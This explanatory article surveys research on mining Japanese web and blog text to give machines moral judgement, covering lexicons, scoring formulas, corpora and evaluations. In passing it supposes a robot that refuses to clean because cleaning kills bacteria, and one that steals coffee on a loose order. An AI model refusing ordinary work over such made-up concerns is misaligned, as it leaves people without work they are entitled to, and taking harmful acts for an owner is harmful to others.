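# Mining common-sense knowledge and situation lexicons from the web for machine moral reasoning

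## Judging an act from what other people have written

Mining common-sense knowledge for machine moral reasoning is an artificial intelligence method in which a program judges an act from what people have written about it. Common-sense knowledge here means what most people know about everyday acts, including their usual causes and results. People put much of it into blogs and comments without meaning to teach anyone. A program can search that text for an act it has not processed before and count the outcomes that writers report. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, computer scientists at Hokkaido University in Japan, have worked on the method with various co-authors since 2005, mostly on Japanese text.

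### Stealing money, step by step

A moral query is an act or situation that somebody asks a system to judge. To answer one, any system of this kind has to acquire statements about acts, recognise which of them describe a similar situation, and turn those into a verdict. *Machine Moral Development* (Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010) follows one query, *okane wo nusumu* ("stealing money"), through an early program that is simple enough to make these steps easy to see.

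The program first rewrites the verb with five Japanese endings that mark a cause or condition, called if-forms, so that the phrase means roughly "because of stealing money" or "if one steals money". A search for the bare phrase would return every mention of theft, including those that don't describe what happened next. The program sends each rewritten phrase to the search engine Yahoo! Japan and keeps up to 500 snippets, the short extracts shown under each result.

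The program recognizes similar situations crudely, by counting any snippet that contains the same noun and the same verb in one of the five forms. It doesn't check who stole, from whom or why, or whether the writer was describing a film. It also never finds a sentence about embezzling a pension fund, because the words differ.

The program searches the snippets for words from two lists, one of about 2,100 Japanese expressions of emotion and one of 134 words for social consequences such as praise, reward, scolding and punishment. For "stealing money" it found nine emotion words, three of them expressing anger and two sadness, and the most frequent social consequences were punishment and reprimand. The 2010 program stopped at this ranking. Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) describe a rule for turning it into a verdict. The rule takes the most frequent category, or the top two if the first does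 not make up more than half of the hits, and calls the act good if two thirds of the result is positive, bad if two thirds is negative, and ambiguous otherwise. With fewer than three hits, the program gives no answer. Anger and sadness together make up five of the nine words and both are negative, so by this rule stealing money is bad.

That is the answer most people would give, though nine words is little evidence for it. For "deceiving somebody", the same program ranked joy first, with 12 of 37 emotion words against 10 for fear, and gave "forgiven" as the likely social consequence. The count does not record whose joy it was. Joy also turned up under "killing 3 people", and Komuda, Ptaszynski and their co-authors guessed that some of the snippets came from video game reviews.

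### Why a list of forbidden verbs fails

A program that flags any act described with a listed bad verb, such as "kill", "steal" or "hit", will misjudge some harmless acts. Rzepka and Araki (2014), in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, give the example of "killing time". A keyword program would find "killing" and classify the act as dangerous, whereas a search for the causes and effects that people mention alongside the whole phrase would show that it isn't. They offer this as an illustration and report no counts for it.

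A dictionary of idioms would handle "killing time", but "kill a germ" is harder because the verb has its ordinary meaning and only the object makes the act harmless. Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, imagine a robot that refuses to clean because cleaning would kill bacteria. They use the term micro-context for the object, tool, place or person attached to an act, with examples such as "drink and drive" and "kill with a hammer". A programmer could list germs, weeds and mosquitoes as exceptions, but would still have to decide less clear cases, such as killing pigs.

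Such a list can also miss harmful orders that contain no forbidden verb. An owner who says "grab me a cup of coffee" may cause a robot to steal one, and a malicious owner could teach a robot that finding out what is on somebody's mind requires opening that person's skull with a can opener.

The same paper reports that searching for consequences can also fail. None of the sentences the program retrieved for "killing a president" contained any word from its lists, so it had nothing to count. A list of forbidden verbs would have judged this act correctly. The case for searching is that many acts are right or wrong depending on their object and circumstances, and it is weakest for acts so rare that hardly anyone describes what followed.

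### Principles and learned judgements

Machine ethics tries to give machines some form of moral behaviour, whereas computer ethics deals with how people use computers. One approach is to program a general rule, perhaps from Kant or the utilitarians, and have the machine work out what the rule implies in each case. The other is to have the machine learn from judgements that people have already made about particular acts, without stating a general rule.

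The Hokkaido group argues that principles presuppose knowledge that a machine lacks. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) wrote that a kitchen robot would have trouble understanding the verb "harm", and proposed machines "imitating millions not few". Somebody who accepts the First Law still needs to know that hot oil burns and that a vacuum cleaner disturbs a sleeping baby. This is a good argument that principles are not enough, but it does not show that a machine can do without them, because knowing that an act will hurt somebody is different from knowing whether the hurt is justified.

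Philosophers distinguish descriptive ethics, which records what people consider right, from normative ethics, which concerns how things should be judged. A program that counts reactions on the web produces a descriptive result. Letting a robot act on that result is a normative decision, which the robot's designers make when they assume that the majority is usually right.

How far the method avoids programmed morality is debatable. Rzepka and Araki (2012), in *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, claim that it requires no programming of any moral rule. This is true of particular acts, since nobody entered a rule that stealing is wrong. But somebody decided that imprisonment counts against an act, that a prize counts in its favor, and that a two-thirds majority is enough. Those choices rest on the assumption that good acts tend to have good results for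 somebody and bad acts tend to have bad ones. The 2010 paper had already noted exceptions: assassins get paid, and accident victims suffer without having done anything wrong.

### Terms and measures

The Hokkaido group moved from the live web to a corpus, a large stored collection of text that a program can search, partly because searching through Yahoo! was slow. The corpus contained about 5.5 billion words from Japanese blogs. A consequence lexicon is a categorized list of words and phrases for what follows an act, whether an emotion such as fear or a social response such as arrest. The consequence lexicon of 2012 pairs categories of opposite polarity, one positive and one negative. It has 25 expressions for awards and 15 for penalties, and 18 for praise and 33 for reprimands.

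Newer systems often use embeddings where older ones used word lists. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. A lexicon contains "pilfer" only if somebody added it, whereas the embedding of "pilfer" will lie near that of "steal" even if nobody has paired them. But words used in similar ways can differ morally, and words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because people use them in the same kinds of sentence.

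Precision, recall and the F-score measure how well a system does. Suppose human raters have decided the right verdict on each of 100 acts, and a program gives verdicts on only 60 of them, 45 of which match the raters' verdicts.

| Measure | What it tells | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the share of answers given that are right | 45 / 60 = 0.75 |
| Recall | the share of all cases for which the program finds the right answer | 45 / 100 = 0.45 |
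| F-score | the harmonic mean of the two | 2 × 0.75 × 0.45 / (0.75 + 0.45) ≈ 0.56 |

The ordinary average of 0.75 and 0.45 is 0.60. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a program cannot earn a high score by answering only the easy cases. A program that gave five verdicts, all correct, would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.05 and an F-score of about 0.10.

In the 2012 paper, Rzepka and Araki appear to use "recall" to mean the share of queries for which the program found anything to base a verdict on, whether or not the verdict was right. They give 72% for the version that searched through Yahoo!, and put its correct judgements at 55.1%. If the second figure is a share of the answers given, the program was right about 40% of the time across all queries, which would be its recall in the strict sense.

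The F-score also treats all mistakes as equal, although calling theft "good" is a worse mistake than calling it "ambiguous", particularly in a machine that may act on the answer. The Hokkaido group therefore separately counts explicit errors, which are verdicts opposite to those of most human raters.

### Four positions and two questions

Researchers disagree about where the statements should come from and when a system should acquire them. Rzepka and Araki search the web, or a corpus taken from it, when a query arrives. Others collect norms in advance by having people write down rules of thumb, such as "it is rude to interrupt", and match each query against the collection. Researchers in case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting solved ones, look for the most similar case that experts have already analysed. Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO did this with cases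 from engineering ethics. Some researchers train a model on text or on people's judgements until it answers without looking anything up, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Delphi in 2021.

Rzepka and Araki criticised the alternatives to their approach in 2015. The English edition of ConceptNet, a store of everyday facts built largely by volunteers, had only 90 entries about restaurants, and the Japanese edition had none. Having specialists supervise a system case by case would be laborious and costly. A small neural network that Marcello Guarini had trained on sentences about killing and allowing to die could label new sentences acceptable or unacceptable but could not explain its labels as SIROCCO could. Rzepka and Araki were building a rival system and wrote before today's language models, so their objection about training especially needs retesting. The group has since taken an interest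 in trained models itself. In *JCommonsenseMorality*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki built a Japanese dataset of common-sense moral judgements to test such models, arguing that most existing datasets reflected the common morality of English speakers.

The choice of method involves two disagreements. The first is over what makes two situations morally alike. Komuda and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that people judge stealing a car to get a woman in labour to hospital far less harshly than stealing one for a joyride, though both acts share a verb and an object. A program that requires a match in every such detail will seldom find any text. Generalising will turn up plenty, but some of it will be misleading. Komuda and colleagues propose rewriting "John killed Jim" as "a human killed a human" before searching, but they also recognise the risk that once a ball and a car are both "objects", a program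 may conclude that people can throw cars. Likeness could be tested by shared words, a shared norm, a shared structure of reasons or nearby embeddings, and these tests will not always pick out the same situations.

The other disagreement is over how much weight the crowd's testimony deserves. In 2014 Rzepka and Araki themselves asked whether most of us are really correct, and they conceded that the average opinion of Japanese bloggers, who are usually anonymous, may not represent Japanese society. They nevertheless held that most people judge others correctly, even when they are wrong about why. Part of the disagreement is about whether what people choose to write gives a fair picture of what happens to them and what they think. Better sampling could help with that, but it would not settle whether a majority can be mistaken about right and wrong. In a lynching, which the 2010 paper mentions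 in passing, a community approves of an act that the law forbids. The consequence lexicon has categories for both law and community approval, but a program that adds up the hits cannot determine which should prevail.

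## Asking the web what usually follows an act

Rzepka and Araki defend imitating the majority by analogy with language. They argue that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as children learn to speak without studying grammar. Hardly anyone seriously considers killing somebody to calm down, even though most people couldn't say exactly why not. If decent behaviour doesn't depend on theory, a programmer who wants a decent household robot can have it do what most people in its culture would do, without settling the theory first.

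The case for consulting the web is strongest where a list of instructions cannot cover every situation. Rzepka and Araki, in *Ideas for the Web-Based Affective Processing*, imagine a robot told to keep the kitchen table clean. Its owner will be glad if it throws away a rotten apple and annoyed if it throws away a fresh one. A knife on the same table needs no attention until a child comes near. No programmer can enter every such combination beforehand, but many people have written about apples, knives and children. Skowron and Araki, in *Voluntary Contributions of Unaware Internet Users*, describe these writers as contributors whom nobody has to motivate or coordinate, though they add that only a small part of the web's content is valid knowledge.

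A few people would write the rules for a rule-following machine, and they may not notice how local their habits are. Rzepka and Araki mention washing one's face after watching television, which is obvious behaviour for Chinese people but can be very rare among Japanese. A program that collects its statements from Japanese pages is more likely to get Japanese habits right.

They call their proposal a safety valve. Its aim is fairly modest, since it only has to block acts that nearly everyone would condemn, and majority opinion is a better guide to those than to hard cases. They wanted to use frequency for the same purpose. By their count, which they do not explain, the web held about 40.9 times more information on what to do about a cut finger than on what to do when one rules the world, so a program could ignore any possibility whose frequency falls below some threshold. Such a threshold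 would exclude grandiose plans, but also any emergency that few people have lived through and described.

The argument's weak point is that it starts from how people behave, while the program can read only what they write. Somebody can act well every day and never blog about it. The analogy with grammar is also loose, because parents explicitly teach their children a good deal about morality. Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009), in *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup*, acknowledge that children draw morals from the stories of parents and other people. They want a machine to find and interpret such stories automatically, so that it can serve as an "internal advisor" when no human supervisor is present.

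### The parts of the crawler

*Bacterium Lingualis* (Rzepka, Araki and Tochinai, 2003) introduced the Hokkaido group's web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and collects what it finds. The crawler is named after an imaginary bacterium that lives in language, and its parts have biological names. The "flagellum" is the search software that moves it through text. The "receptors" calculate whether people like or dislike what the crawler comes across. One memory holds the word chains it has found, and another holds general patterns derived from them.

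The last part, the "Good Feeling cell", contains the one goal that the designers supplied. Drawing on the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, they assume that people do everything in order to feel good. If a user tells the robot that he is cold, the program first works out whether being cold is a bad state for him. If it is, the program looks up what people usually do about it, compares the options with what the robot can physically do, and proposes one.

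The crawler relies on Japanese particles, short words that follow a noun and mark its role in the sentence. The particles that most often followed "Sapporo" were *ni* ("to"), with about 94,000 hits, *de* ("at"), with about 80,000, and *kara* ("from"), with 41,700. This profile is typical of places. The program then builds a chain of words by repeatedly searching for what most often comes next. To generalise, it replaces "Sapporo" with another noun of the same profile and checks whether the new chain also occurs in real text. If it does, the program stores the chain as a pattern for all nouns with that profile.

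In *Toward Fully Automatic Categorization for Commonsense Processing*, Rzepka, Itoh and Araki used about 3.3 million sentences from the web to group 18,673 nouns by how the particles they took ranked in frequency. When they also used frequent verbs to pick out places, one group contained "department store", "kiosk" and "cave", but wrongly included "charm", "feelings" and "thallium". They planned to remove such errors with further counts, since people don't write about working at feelings as they do about working at a place.

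### Positiveness

Positiveness is the crawler's measure of whether people regard something as good or bad. In its simplest form, the program counts how often people write that they dislike, hate, like or love a thing, and gives the two stronger verbs a weight of 1.3. Rzepka and Araki print the formula as follows:

Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

In an invented example, a search finds 30 pages where "disliked" appears next to some object, 10 with "hated", 100 with "liked" and 20 with "loved".

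(30 + 1.3 × 10) / (100 + 1.3 × 20) = 43 / 126 ≈ 0.34

If another 100 people now write that they dislike the object, the value rises to 143 / 126, or about 1.13, so the formula as printed measures dislike. Yet in the surrounding text a low value is bad, and the robot acts when Positiveness drops. In the earlier paper, Rzepka and Araki print the same fraction beside a scale on which 5 means "very positive" and 1 means "very negative". Most likely they swapped the numerator and denominator once and then copied the error. With the fraction inverted, the example gives 126 / 43, or about 2.93, and the extra 100 dislikes lower it to about 0.88, which matches the text.

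Even with the fraction inverted, readers cannot tell whether 2.93 counts as positive or neutral, because Rzepka and Araki do not say where the boundaries between the five levels lie. The ratio also doesn't show how much evidence there is, since three likes against one dislike give the same value as three thousand against one thousand.

The measure picks up some effects of context. "Beer" came out as positive, "cold beer" as very positive and "warm beer" as negative, though nobody had entered a rule about temperature. But it averages over people with different interests. Most people enjoy sweets, while the mother of a small child may worry about its teeth. The results also depend on who writes web pages. The program found that most of these writers like it when it rains, but Rzepka and Araki themselves doubted that this holds for people in general.

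Rzepka and Araki tested the measure by having ten students rate 90 words that the program had selected as having clearly good or bad associations. The students considered 36.3% of the words neutral. The researchers then took five words that most students had found neutral and had the program look for circumstances that would make each one good or bad. For "atmosphere" it retrieved two sensible examples, the calm of a little bar and the irritation before a game. For "combination" its positive example was two people who can't eat garlic, and its negative one was a hero and heroine, with no reason given. By 2009 Rzepka and colleagues had moved from a single scale to ten kinds of emotion.

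### Why frequency, and why blogs

The crawler's other measure, Usualness, is the frequency of an expression. The group first used it in a conversation program, which chose the rarer of a user's keywords as the topic on the assumption that people find rare things more interesting. The 2005 paper uses it to tell "correct from wrong". If a combination of words does not occur on the web, the program treats the situation as abnormal.

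Rzepka and Araki justify this by treating the web as a kind of brain. They reason that repeated experiences become common sense, so the more often people describe something, the safer it is to assume that everybody knows it. One dramatic event may change a person's life, but only the repetition of small events teaches what normally happens. They admit that the majority may not always be right and propose to keep the assumption for as long as it works. Their example of a common error is the height of Mount Everest, which most people have slightly wrong because satellites have measured it again. They consider such mistakes harmless because they don't affect everyday life, but a widespread belief in a bad remedy for burns would be harmful.

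They preferred personal pages to newspapers for the same reason. They thought newspapers contained too few descriptions of everyday events, how physical objects affect one another, and people's natural reactions. Other researchers avoided blogs because so many bloggers describe much the same ordinary life, but this sameness helps a program that learns from repetition.

Even bloggers, however, leave out a lot that is too obvious to mention, and this reporting bias weakens the link between how often people write about something and how often it happens. The problem persisted as the web grew. In *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums*, Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019) still named sparse and biased online sources as the main difficulty, and turned to the questions people type into search engines or post on forums. Someone who asks why cats purr assumes that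 they do, a fact few people would bother to state.

### Scripts, causes and exceptions

Liking and frequency describe a thing or an act by itself. To find out what an act leads to, the crawler has to connect it with other acts, so the group borrowed Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's idea of a script, a stereotyped sequence of actions that makes up a familiar situation. In a restaurant, people order, eat, pay and leave, so anyone who hears that a customer ordered and left will wonder whether the customer paid.

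Rzepka and colleagues retrieve scripts using the Japanese *-te* form, a verb ending that joins two actions when one follows the other. A search for "eat" with this ending brings up "pay", and "pay" brings up "leave". The program then adds the nouns that most often accompany each verb, such as dinner or bread for "eat" and fee or money for "pay". Some of these nouns belong to other situations. People often pay at a bank, but "bank" seldom occurs with "eat", so the program drops it from the restaurant script. A search took 49.3 seconds on average, and the group had time to confirm only three places: restaurants, hotels and department stores.

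Scripts matter for moral judgement because the same act can be innocent in one sequence of events and not in another. Escaping is neutral in itself, but Rzepka and Araki point out that it becomes negative as part of a robbery, which a program that looked up only "escape" would miss.

When the crawler can't find a whole script in the text, it looks for single causes and effects using the if-forms. Ge, Rzepka and Araki (2005) used three of these verb endings and concluded that the Japanese pages indexed by an ordinary search engine were enough to discover common causal relationships. The crawler also searches for exceptions, cases in which a usual opinion or behaviour doesn't hold, such as the mother who worries about sweets. A moral system needs this part most, but the group specifies it in the least detail. They explain its purpose but give no procedure for deciding when an exception should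 override the general rule.

Rzepka and Araki planned to test this approach on a simulated robot in a one-room flat, where it would face fires and intruders while its owner was out. They expected the robot to choose to call the emergency services. But they also raised a problem with their principle. Most people who meet an intruder may get scared and do nothing, so a robot that copies the majority would be useless when its owner most needs it.

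### How natural the results seemed to people

Rzepka, Ge and Araki (2005), in *Naturalness of an Utterance Based on the Automatically Retrieved Commonsense*, report that users found conversational utterances built on the group's common-sense knowledge more natural than those of classic methods such as word-spotting, in which a program reacts to keywords. Ge, Rzepka and Araki describe a more detailed evaluation in *Machines Having Other Ideas than Ours?*. They chose 34 short descriptions that users had entered through a web page, each with a place, an object and a verb. Some were ordinary, such as buying a lunch box at a convenience store, and some were deliberately or accidentally strange, such as washing a book in a refrigerator.

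The program labelled each description natural or unnatural, first as a whole and then with only the object or only the place. It also proposed an action that might come before and one that might come after. Ten judges rated how accurate each label was, or how natural each proposed action was, from 0 to 5. They used the same scale to rate how useful the knowledge would be to a housework robot.

| What the judges marked | Accuracy or naturalness | Usefulness |
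|---|---|---|
| Label for the whole description | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Label for object and verb | 85% | 80.2% |
| Label for place and verb | 57% | 54% |
| Proposed previous action | 67.8% | 61.2% |
| Proposed next action | 55% | 45.5% |

These percentages are average marks, not shares of correct answers. For example, the previous actions received 3.39 out of 5 for naturalness, or 67.8%, which does not mean that the judges found two thirds of them natural.

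The program did best with objects and verbs. Ge and colleagues explain that verbs are closely tied to their objects, whereas people differ a good deal over where an activity seems natural. Yet the place often determines whether an act is acceptable. The proposed next actions received the lowest marks for usefulness, although judging an act by its consequences requires knowing what happens next. The program found no next action for 9 of the 34 descriptions, and some of its other proposals were odd. It followed washing a refrigerator with looking out at the sea, and eating trash with a dying fish.

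The program proposed driving the car as the next action after drinking alcohol at the cinema. This may be a realistic prediction, since some people do drive home after drinking, but it would be dangerous as guidance. A system that treats what is usual as correct cannot distinguish prediction from guidance.

The judges also disagreed with each other. One gave 0 and another 5 to the statement that buying fruit is natural, but the judge who gave 0 rated the statement more useful than the other did. Ge and colleagues concluded that common sense depends too much on personal judgement to be evaluated fairly by itself, and that researchers should instead evaluate how well machines that use it perform on particular tasks. That is reasonable, but it casts some doubt on the idea of an average opinion, because if ten people can't agree about buying fruit, their average may not describe any of them.

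### From search engines to a stored corpus

The group had worked with stored text from the beginning. Its first crawl gathered almost three million Japanese web pages and kept about 2.09 million documents, roughly 20 gigabytes. The group used Google to get more accurate frequencies, which made the research dependent on a company's search service. In *Web-Based Five Senses Input Simulation*, Rzepka and Araki (2013) explain that they had left one of their projects mostly untouched for ten years because they had limited access to internet data. They then turned to the corpus of Japanese blogs from the service Ameba and searched it with the open-source software Solr, which was about as fast as Google.

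The corpus contains about 12 million blog entries. Ameba's fixed page layout made it easy to strip out everything that was not blog text, and no company limited the number of queries. *Replacing Sensors with Text Occurrences for Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition* (Rzepka, Krawczyk and Araki, 2015) describes searches with 15 if-forms, compared with five in the 2010 program. Because the program had whole blog entries rather than snippets, it could discard repeated sentences and ignore an outcome that the writer negated. It could also require the outcome to come after the act, so that "I used to be happy but then I became ill" would not count as evidence that illness brings happiness. A stored corpus also lets other researchers repeat a search and get the same result, which a live search engine does not guarantee.

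At twelve million entries, the corpus was small compared with the web, and Rzepka and colleagues acknowledge that its size limited the queries to single acts such as "killing a dolphin". That made it harder to take account of the micro-context that the group considered decisive. The corpus was also fixed, whereas Rzepka and Araki had valued the web because its contents change with people's opinions. All the text came from users of a single blog service.

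The corpus was good enough to check individual facts. In *Automatic Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge for Refining Japanese ConceptNet*, Shudo, Rzepka and Araki used blog text to test Japanese ConceptNet entries. They report relatively high precision for entries about what a thing is made of, what people use it for and where it is found.

### Text in place of sensors

A robot judging how bad it is to hit somebody with an object needs to know whether the object is hard or soft. Rzepka and colleagues asked whether a program could get such knowledge from blogs instead of from touch. They collected 36 Japanese words for what people see, 34 for what they feel, 31 for sounds, 14 for tastes and 6 for smells. The program searched for each word directly before a noun, as in "hard stone". It ignored combinations with fewer than ten hits to exclude peculiar ones such as "black snow".

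The first trial used 90 nouns from 127 phrases, such as "to steal a car" and "to call a doctor". Precision was 0.96 and recall 0.43, for an F-score of 0.60. The only error in 30 retrievals was a "deep" novel, where "deep" was a metaphor. The second trial used 289 nouns for tools, decorations and monuments from a thesaurus. Precision remained high at 0.92, but recall fell to 0.08 and the F-score to 0.15, because many of the nouns never appeared in the corpus. With only the nouns that occurred at least ten times, recall was 0.42 and the F-score 0.57.

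The program was nearly always right when it found something, but it usually found nothing. The precision figures are less reliable than they look, since Rzepka alone rated the output of the first trial and 30 retrievals is a small sample. The recall figures matter more for moral reasoning. Even for common nouns and a property as simple as whether a thing is heavy, the program missed more than half of what it should have found.

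When a program has too little text about something, Rzepka and colleagues suggest using text about a related word, such as "snakes" for "anacondas". They also propose treating the absence of text as evidence. If nobody writes about hot floors, a robot that measures a hot floor has reason to suspect danger. With recall this low, though, the absence will often mean only that the corpus is too small.

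### Learning rules instead of counting sentences

All of these searches can find a fact only if someone has stated it in a sentence. In *Machines with WebSense*, Loizos Michael, a computer scientist at the Open University of Cyprus, tries to recover knowledge that nobody states. His program reads pages in advance, turns sentences into logical statements and learns rules from them, so it can draw conclusions that no single page contains. He calls the result "websense" to distinguish it from common sense. It includes expert knowledge, but also cultural biases, misconceptions, fiction and deliberate lies. If many film heroes are healthy, popular, heavy smokers, the program may learn that smoking is good for people.

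One of its rules determines whether something is a file. Each condition in the rule has a weight, and the program classifies the thing as a file if the weights of the conditions it meets add up to more than 1.0.

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Something rogue scans it | 0.963 |
| Somebody or something shares it | 1.627 |
| It has a program | 0.646 |
| Somebody or something opens it | 1.593 |

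Sharing is sufficient by itself. A rogue scan alone is not sufficient, but a rogue scan of a thing that has a program gives 1.609, which is enough. The system learns the weights with the Winnow algorithm, which applies the current rule to a sentence and predicts whether the thing is a file. After a false alarm, it reduces the weights of the conditions that were met, and after a miss it increases them. Text rarely mentions what a thing is not, so the system picks other things at random and assumes they are not files.

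Michael can draw on mathematical results which show that rules learned in this way will probably be approximately correct. The Hokkaido searches have no such guarantee. Michael's guarantee holds only if the training examples are independent draws from one source, which he concedes may not be true of real text, and it covers agreement with what people write on the web, not with the facts. His rules are also harder to check. Anybody can read the sentences that a search for "killing 3 people" retrieves and see whether some are about video games, whereas a reader can't tell from a weight of 0.963 which text it came from. WebSense also doesn't assign any value to its conclusions, so a moral system would still need something like Positiveness to do that.

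Michael's evaluation was small and informal. He trained the program only on pages that contained the word "spyware", gave a few people a small number of queries he had selected, and corrected the grammar of the responses by hand. He reports that the participants found the conclusions appropriate in that context, but gives no scores. The program inferred from "members share something" that members share files, and from "people who steal from others" that the people are hackers. The second inference is reasonable on a page about spyware but would be wrong for other thieves, such as pickpockets.

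## Lexicons that record what an act led to

A search for an act returns perhaps several hundred sentences that mention it. The Hokkaido programs match these sentences against lexicons of outcomes and use the matches to decide which acts are similar, rather than comparing the acts directly. "Stealing money" and "embezzling a pension fund" share no words, but if writers mention anger and arrests after both, the programs put them in the same categories and give them the same verdict.

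This method doesn't require anyone to list synonyms for every crime, but its results depend heavily on the choice of outcome categories. Very broad categories make unrelated acts look alike, while very narrow ones may make close variants of the same act look different.

### Ten classes of emotion

The largest lexicon comes from the *Dictionary of Emotive Expressions*, which Akira Nakamura compiled from Japanese literature. It contains single words such as *ureshii* ("happy"), idioms such as *mushizu ga hashiru* ("it gives me the creeps") and comparisons such as "sadness like a physical pain". Nakamura sorted them into ten classes, which the group considers better suited to Japanese than Western classifications are.

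Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues used the dictionary to tag emotions throughout the Ameba corpus (*Annotating Affective Information on 5.5 Billion Word Corpus of Japanese Blogs*). The table below combines their figures with the polarity that Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki gave each class in *Praiseworthy Acts Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories* (2016). Rzepka's team left out excitement and surprise because neither is clearly good or bad.

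| Class | Expressions in the dictionary | Share of emotion tags in the blogs | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 224 | 31% | positive |
| Dislike | 532 | 20% | negative |
| Fondness | 197 | 19% | positive |
| Fear | 147 | 6% | negative |
| Relief | 106 | 6% | positive |
| Excitement | 269 | 5% | none |
| Surprise | 129 | 5% | none |
| Gloom or sadness | 232 | 4% | negative |
| Anger | 199 | 2% | negative |
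| Shame | 65 | 2% | negative |

Ptaszynski and colleagues checked whether some classes collected more hits because they contained more expressions. The correlation was 0.38, which was not statistically significant, but a real correlation of that size would be hard to detect with only ten classes.

The group's papers give different sizes for the lexicon. Komuda and colleagues give 2,100 expressions, which is also the sum of the class sizes above. Rzepka and Araki's 2013 paper, *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, gives 1,677, although the class sizes it prints add up to 2,100. The version in the 2016 paper has 526 positive and 756 negative expressions, whereas the class sizes above would give 527 and 1,175. The shorter version is therefore probably missing about 420 negative expressions and hardly any positive ones. If so, results from the two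 versions are not strictly comparable, because the shorter one has fewer expressions for detecting bad outcomes.

Many of Nakamura's literary expressions are archaic and rarely occur in blogs. In 2012 Rzepka and Araki kept only 145 frequent ones, which reduced the average search from 40.3 to 7.1 seconds and brought the verdicts closer to those of human raters. The software package *mlask-official* instead expands Nakamura's dictionary, merging it with two others and with automatically extracted expressions, for a total of about 4,700 in the same ten classes. Unlike the 2013 program, it also handles negation, so it classifies "I don't dislike him" as positive.

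### Rewards, punishments and Kohlberg's stages

Emotion words record how people felt but not how others treated the person who acted. To capture that treatment, Komuda and colleagues made a second lexicon by hand, based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. Children first try to avoid punishment and then ask what they can gain. Later they care about other people's approval, and after that about law and order. The last stages concern the social contract and universal principles.

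| Positive category | Items | Negative category | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 18 | Reprimand | 33 |
| Award | 25 | Penalty | 15 |
| Approval by society | 8 | Disapproval by society | 8 |
| Legal | 8 | Illegal | 8 |
| Forgivable | 6 | Unforgivable | 5 |

The lexicon has 65 positive and 69 negative items, 134 in total. Rzepka and Araki say they wanted ten categories so they could compare the results with Nakamura's ten classes. They took most of the words from Japanese thesauri and added popular phrases of praise and criticism. Different spellings and verb forms, such as *homeru* ("praise") and *hometa* ("praised"), have separate entries, so the lexicon probably contains far fewer than 134 distinct words.

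The lexicon covers only the outcomes that matter at Kohlberg's earlier stages. It has no category for breaking a universal principle, because that has no typical result that a program could look for. Komuda and colleagues describe the danger of judging by punishment alone. If parents ground a child for a day for killing his hamster but for a week for spoiling his dinner with sweets, he will conclude that the sweets were worse. The lexicon would miss even this difference in severity, because it ignores how long a punishment lasts and puts fines and imprisonment in the same category.

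The 2010 program, which searched Yahoo! snippets, also assigned social consequences to some acts that rarely have any. It gave "penalty" as the likely consequence of driving after drinking, but also of telling a lie, having sex and eating beef. It gave "agreement" for eating pork and "reward" for flowers blooming. The paper does not include the snippets that produced these results, so the cause is uncertain. Articles about meat scandals are one possible cause.

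Komuda and colleagues asked a group of men between 20 and 35 to rate twelve situations from −5 to 5, including killing a sick dog, being robbed of 10 dollars and being robbed of 100 dollars. The men agreed completely on only about 11% of the answers, so the researchers did not compare the program's results with human judgements and instead tested it on a different set of one hundred queries. They called many of the results promising but gave no score.

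### Comparing acts by their outcomes

The emotion counts from 2010 show how well outcomes measure similarity. Komuda and colleagues did not calculate any similarities, so the figures here were newly calculated from their printed counts.

| Query | Emotions listed | All emotion hits |
|---|---|---|
| "to fire somebody" | fear 7, joy 6, excitement 6, relief 5, anger 4 | 40 |
| "to be fired" | sadness 6, fear 5, joy 4 | 25 |
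| "someone has killed a man" | fear 32, excitement 16, sadness 15 | 97 |
| "has killed mother" | dislike 36, anger 16, shock 13 | 110 |
| "son marrying someone" | joy 88, fondness 8 | 99 |

Cosine similarity compares the proportions in two such lists. It is 1 if two acts have the same emotions in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. To calculate it, one multiplies the two counts for each emotion that both lists contain and adds up the results. One then divides by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Firing somebody and killing a man share fear and excitement:

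(7 × 32 + 6 × 16) / (√162 × √1505) = 320 / 493.8 ≈ 0.65

"Has killed mother" shares no listed emotion with "someone has killed a man", so their similarity is 0. By these counts, killing a man is more similar to firing an employee than to killing one's mother, and more similar still to being fired, at 0.73.

However, the tables in the 2010 paper list only the most frequent emotions, which leaves out 34 of the 97 hits for killing a man and 45 of the 110 for killing one's mother. If the missing hits for each killing were mostly emotions listed for the other, the similarity could be as high as about 0.78. The similarity of zero therefore shows only that the most frequent reactions differ. This is less surprising than it first looks, because people may fear an unknown killer and feel disgust at somebody who kills his mother.

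The wording of a query also affects the result. For "being deceived" the program found joy 25 times and sadness 17 times, and for "being tricked" it found sadness 10 times and excitement 4 times. The two queries have a similarity of 0.52, lower than that of firing and killing. But the paper gives the same transliteration, *hito ni damasareru*, for both, so they may differ only in how the Japanese is spelled.

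Raw counts are also not adjusted for how common each emotion is in general. Joy came first for "deceiving somebody", for example, with 32% of the hits, but it also accounts for 31% of all emotion tags in the blog corpus, so randomly chosen blog sentences would give roughly the same result. Fear accounted for 27% of the hits but only 6% of the tags, more than four times its usual share. Dividing each count by the emotion's general frequency would have ranked fear well above joy, which seems a better description of deceit. The comparison is rough, since the hits came from Yahoo! snippets and the tags from blogs, but it suggests that some of the odd results come from the arithmetic and not from what people wrote.

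### Reducing emotions to good and bad

If the program needs only a verdict, it can add up the positive classes and the negative classes separately. This changes the similarities to "someone has killed a man" as follows, using the polarity from the first table and counting shock as surprise.

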